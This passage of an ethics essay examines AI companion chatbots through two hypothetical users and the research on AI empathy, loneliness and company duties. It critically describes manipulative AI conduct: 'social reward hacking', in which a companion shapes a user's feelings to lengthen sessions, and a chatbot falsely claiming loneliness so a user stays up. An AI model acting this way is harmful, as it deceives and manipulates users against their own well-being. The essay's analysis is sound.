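Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, accepts that AI can recognize emotions and discuss them usefully, but she objects that it gives up nothing to do so. "Empathy is hard work," she told an audience, according to The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), and people value the time and effort that someone puts into listening.

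*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) gives a practical reason for this. People use human empathy to judge how close a relationship is and what they can expect from it later, and empathy is less informative when it takes little effort or is automated. If a neighbor listens to Walter for an hour, he has some reason to think she might also collect his prescription, but four hours of conversation with a chatbot give him no reason to think anyone will.

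Experiments support part of this. Perry has shown that many people prefer a human's message to an AI's even when the words are identical, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* reports that participants would even wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately. Inzlicht doesn't dispute the pattern. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review he wrote with Perry and others, concludes that people rate AI's language as more empathic, but rate the same text lower if they think AI wrote it and still prefer empathy from humans.

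So the two sides largely agree on the evidence but disagree about what follows from it. Preferring to wait for a human reply makes sense only if one is coming. On most days nobody is going to write to Walter, whereas Lena has roommates in the next room she could talk to.

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, also argues that chatbots are deceptive. In *Artificial Intimacy*, a talk at Harvard, Turkle (2023) argued that they can offer only "pretend empathy" because they have not lived a human life and do not feel any of the troubles people describe to them. Cooperman (2026), in an essay about Turkle's 2026 book of the same title, quotes her claim that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception."

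That seems too strong. Most adults who use a companion know that it is software, and Turkle herself has said that many people find pretend empathy fairly satisfying, according to Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024). Readers of a first-person novel aren't deceived by the "I" either. Inzlicht and colleagues agree with her that hiding the source would be dishonest and manipulative, but they think people can benefit from expressions of empathy even when those people believe the empathy is simulated.

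A narrower charge of deception is harder to answer. Someone can know that a chatbot is software and still act on a false statement it makes about itself. If Lena types that she is going to bed and her character replies that it will be lonely, the app has given her a false reason to stay. The same line may be harmless in a story she has chosen to write, but it becomes a deception when it affects a decision outside the story.

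Disclosure also works least well in Bloom's most sympathetic example, a woman with dementia, who may forget within minutes that she is talking to a machine. Her family or caregivers would have to decide for her whether the comfort is worth the confusion, as they already do with some medicines. The company shouldn't assume she consents because she keeps talking.

### Displaced friends and the uses of loneliness

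A chatbot can displace human contact only for people who have some. Lena gets invitations that she could turn down to spend time with her chatbot. Walter's chatbot mostly replaces television, though he could lose company indirectly if his daughter felt less need to visit. Inzlicht and colleagues mention a related risk, that people will leave expressing concern for one another to AI.

It is not clear whether heavy use makes people lonelier, but there is some evidence that people's preferences change. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, even participants who could talk about anything they liked became less inclined to take personal matters to a human. Shi and colleagues report that these participants' preference for humans fell by 5.4% over the month and their preference for AI rose by 9.5%. These are stated preferences, and nobody checked whether the participants confided less in their friends.

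Bloom worries about what happens if companions succeed in relieving loneliness. He compares loneliness to hunger, an unpleasant signal that makes people do something they need to do. It pushes them to text a friend or go to brunch, and to ask what they are doing that drives others away. A companion that always seems fascinated can take away both the discomfort and what people would learn from it. He imagines a teenager who never learns to notice when he is boring people, because his companion never seems bored.

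Bloom makes an exception for people who can't act on the signal that loneliness gives them, especially some who are elderly or cognitively impaired, because for them loneliness is only needless suffering. So he can defend companions for these people and still worry about them for everyone else. Walter seems to fall only partly under the exception. He is housebound and can't go to brunch, but loneliness could still prompt him to phone an old colleague or join an online chess club.

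One problem with the analogy is that a signal can be too strong to be useful. A person in severe pain may be unable to get to a doctor, and someone who has been lonely for years may be too ashamed or discouraged to call anyone. Some relief might make the call easier. In the trial that compared Replika with word games, the Replika group wanted more human contact for a while. But they chatted for only minutes a day, so the result may not apply to Lena, who chats for four hours every night.

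Bloom also points out that users can ask a chatbot for less flattery and more disagreement. Lena could do that, but at one in the morning she probably doesn't want a chatbot that tells her to go to bed.

### Shaping the wish and then satisfying it

Both users want more, but this is weak evidence that the app is good for them, though a company might reasonably take it as a sign that it is. Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the British trial of warm and cold chatbots, has helped to explain why. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) begins with a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot without meaning to. He talked to it for hours without a break, enjoyed its company more than that of almost anyone he knew, and afterwards wrote, "I never thought I could be so easily emotionally hijacked."

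AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want or what is good for them. Developers often treat what people want as fixed, so they train the system to provide it and use people's feedback to check the result. But a chatbot that someone talks to every day can change both what that person wants and how they judge the replies. Kirk and colleagues use the term socioaffective alignment for aligning a system with human goals while accounting for this two-way influence.

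When it goes wrong, the result can be what Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well by doing something its designers didn't want. A cleaning robot, for example, might knock over vases so that it can clean up the mess. In the social version, an AI uses social cues to shape someone's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn it a short-term reward, such as a longer conversation or a high rating, but harm the person's long-term well-being. A companion that made Lena feel that her roommates didn't understand her, and then comforted her about it, would be acting much like the robot. Kirk and colleagues think this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because there is no obvious attacker to guard against.

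A user's wish for more of an app is weaker evidence that the app is good for them if the app influences that wish. Suppose the company thinks the app is equally likely to be good or bad for a given user, and that 90% of the people who benefit want more. If the app didn't influence people's wishes, perhaps only 20% of those it harmed would want more, and a user's wish for more would raise the chance that the app was good for them from 50% to 82%. But if the app makes 80% of the people it harms want more, the same wish raises the chance only to 53%. Asking a million users wouldn't solve this, because the app would influence all their answers.

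A preference can be legitimate even if a relationship has changed it. A friend who loves opera may teach someone else to love it, and nobody finds the new enthusiasm suspect. Kirk and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell legitimate changes from undue influence. They want systems to help people recognize patterns in the relationship that they would not endorse on reflection. Walter might be quite happy to learn that he came to like the chatbot because it remembers his wife's name, but Lena might be less happy that its cliffhangers come at midnight because earlier users stayed up for them.

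The case of Allan Brooks shows that reflection isn't a perfect test. Its results can depend on when someone reflects. When Lena signs up, a company could ask how long she would like to spend on the app, then ask again after she has spent a week away from it. She wouldn't have tried the product when she first answered, and it might already have changed her by the second time. But if she said "about half an hour" both times, it would be hard to argue that she wants to spend four hours a night on it.

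Kirk and colleagues divide the problem into three dilemmas, each linked to a basic psychological need. The first is the conflict between a person's present and future interests, which concerns competence, the sense of being able to do things and change one's situation. The second is how people can make their own choices when the relationship keeps changing what they prefer, which concerns autonomy. The third is how to balance AI company with human company, which concerns the need to belong. Lena faces all three every night. For Walter, the first hardly arises because his afternoon conversations do little harm to his future, and the third is mild as long as his visitors keep coming.

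### Which arguments apply to Walter and Lena

| Argument | Walter | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Adults may decide how to spend their time | Applies | Applies, but she also wants to stop at midnight |
| No better company is available | Applies on most days | Does not apply |
| Feeling heard has value | Applies | Applies, though probably not to the fourth hour |
| The seller profits from weak self-control | Applies only if the company tries to keep him lonely | Applies if the app makes it harder to stop |
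| The chatbot gives nothing of its own | Matters if he relies on it for practical help | Matters more, since she is neglecting people who could help |
| It displaces human contact | Applies only if his visitors come less often | Applies |
| It dulls a useful signal | Applies weakly | Applies strongly |
| It may have created the wish for more | Possible, at little cost | Possible, at high cost |

Offering Walter the app seems right, and there is no good reason to limit his use. If the company did, he would lose something he values and spend the afternoon watching television instead. The company did nothing wrong by offering Lena a companion, and letting her continue may not be wrong either, but it would be wrong to do anything that makes her nights on the app longer.

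These judgments depend on a few facts that could easily have been different. If Lena's roommates bullied her, the character might be the best company she had that term. If Walter's chatbot agreed with every complaint about his daughter until he told her not to visit, his four hours would do more damage than Lena's. Age and illness matter less than what the hours replace and how the chatbot responds.

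### What a company can know about either of them

Walter and Lena look much the same in the company's records. Each spends 28 hours a week on the app, pays on time and rarely misses a day. Bhargava and Velasquez call excessive time "defeasible evidence" of addiction, meaning that other facts can outweigh it. Most of those facts are about sleep, friends and work, which happen outside the app.

The hour of the night is a better clue, but a retired man with insomnia also chats at two in the morning, and so does a nurse coming off a late shift. The conversations might contain more clues, if Lena mentions a lecture she missed or Walter mentions his daughter. To use them, the company would have to search people's most private conversations for signs of trouble and keep a record of what it found. If the court approves the sale of Character.AI's app, such records could pass to a new owner. The company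 could ask users instead, but the app may have influenced their answers.

When a company can't tell users like Walter from users like Lena, it should consider how each measure would affect the people it isn't meant for. A two-hour cap would halve Walter's daily companionship to save Lena two hours that she might spend on another app. Asking at one in the morning whether the user meant to be asleep would take only a few seconds of Walter's time if he happened to be up. The company can also ban pressure to stay without knowing who is who, because neither of them benefits from it. A company that can't identify Lena can reasonably let her continue, but it has no such excuse for encouraging her.

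### Permitting, encouraging and earning more

Permission is the easiest of the three to defend, though not in every case. A bartender does nothing wrong by serving a stranger a third drink, unless the bartender knows the customer is driving home. Once Lena has told the chatbot that she is failing her course because of these nights, the company can no longer claim that it couldn't have known, even if no employee has read the message. It then owes her at least an honest reply about the problem.

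Encouraging people to stay longer needs a better justification because it changes what they do. Some encouragement is harmless, such as making characters funnier. It is objectionable when it works whether or not the extra time is any good, for example by making people feel guilty for leaving. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine a café that secretly makes a customer's coffee more addictive with every cup. They rightly think the café would behave less badly if it told her, but most customers would still prefer ordinary coffee.

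Earning more from longer use isn't wrong in itself. Music teachers, for example, charge by the hour. But it gives a company a reason to overlook whether its users' time is well spent. Bhargava and Velasquez argue that advertising does this to an unusual degree, because a business that sells advertising needs people to keep using its product. A cigarette company still makes money if customers throw away the cigarettes they buy, and a streaming service doesn't need its subscribers to binge.

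A flat subscription removes the company's reason to keep Lena up late. But the company still has a reason to make her dependent, because people who can't bear to lose a companion are very likely to renew. Charging by the minute would give both users a reason to stop, but it would take the most money from Walter, who has the fewest alternatives.

### Children, companions and assistants

The case for offering long hours of companionship is much weaker for minors. The argument from freedom applies only partly, because children don't yet have an adult's capacity to choose, and Bhargava and Velasquez add that they are especially susceptible to addiction. Loneliness is also more useful to someone still learning to make friends. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, worries in the Association for Psychological Science article about "emotional offloading," in which people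 who always take their problems to AI don't develop the skills to handle them.

Disclosure may not work for young children either. Cooperman retells Turkle's account of an eight-year-old in Chicago who uses the same phone to call his grandparents in China and to talk to ChatGPT. He sees the chatbot and his grandparents as the same kind of thing, personalities he can reach by phone, so a notice that the chatbot is artificial might mean little to him.

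The hard case is a 15-year-old whose parents are hostile and who has nobody else to confide in. She needs an adult who can do something about her home, and a companion that makes the situation bearable could delay her finding one, even if she seems to fall under Bloom's exception for people who can't act on their loneliness. The company owes her a way to reach such an adult. Simply cutting her off would leave her with hostile parents and nobody to confide in.

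A company that advertises an AI friend invites people to rely on that friend, so the company should expect users like Walter and Lena and plan for both before launch. The maker of a general-purpose assistant hasn't invited people to rely on it this way, and most of its users want help with tasks such as spreadsheets.

Shi and colleagues argue that a company's duties should still depend on how people use its product, since many come to rely on an assistant for emotional support without seeking it. They propose that an assistant should tell users when a conversation changes from a task to emotional support. This would help people notice a habit forming, but it could also feel like a rebuff because it would come just as they had started to confide.

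In one respect, the maker of an assistant has a greater duty than the maker of a separate companion app, because the assistant can be harder to avoid. Bhargava and Velasquez argue that internet addiction is especially difficult because people can't avoid the internet the way a former gambler avoids casinos. Lena could delete a separate app, but if her character were on the assistant she uses for coursework, she would have to open it every time she had an essay to write.

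### How to divide the responsibility

In *Irresponsible Counselors*, Bertina and Shakeri (2026) doubt that anyone is clearly responsible for what a chatbot tells a lonely person. The person feels understood by a counselor, but the model has no intentions, and responsibility is spread among its designers, the company providing it, regulators and the user. They connect this to what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a system that learns does something no one person chose or could have predicted.

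The gap is real for single replies, since nobody at the company decided what Lena's character would say to her at 2:14 on a Thursday morning. It is much smaller for patterns across millions of conversations, because people at the company chose the training data, the reward and the measure of success, and could see that sessions were getting longer. A California jury has held Meta and Google liable for fueling a young woman's childhood addiction to their platforms, as Lawson notes in *Simone Weil, the attention economy, and the annihilation of autonomy*, although nobody at either company picks each item that a user sees.

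Users are responsible for what they can control and understand. Lena knows she has a class at nine, and it would be condescending to say she bears no responsibility for her lost sleep. But she is less responsible if the company works against her attempts to stop, particularly in ways she can't see. Walter is responsible for continuing to answer his daughter's calls.

Unlike the other two, the state can require companies to release figures on how long people talk, set rules for minors so that a careful company doesn't lose its customers to a careless one, and forbid designs that make it hard for people to leave. It is also the only one of the three that can do much about the shortage of human company. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth, says in the Association for Psychological Science article that people with access to high-quality human empathy would probably be less likely to turn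 to AI.

No government will pay $36,500 a year for someone to sit with Walter every afternoon. At the same assumed rate, a weekly two-hour visit would cost $2,600 a year. The visitor could notice that Walter has lost weight or that his breathing is worse than the week before, and Walter would still have the chatbot on the other afternoons.
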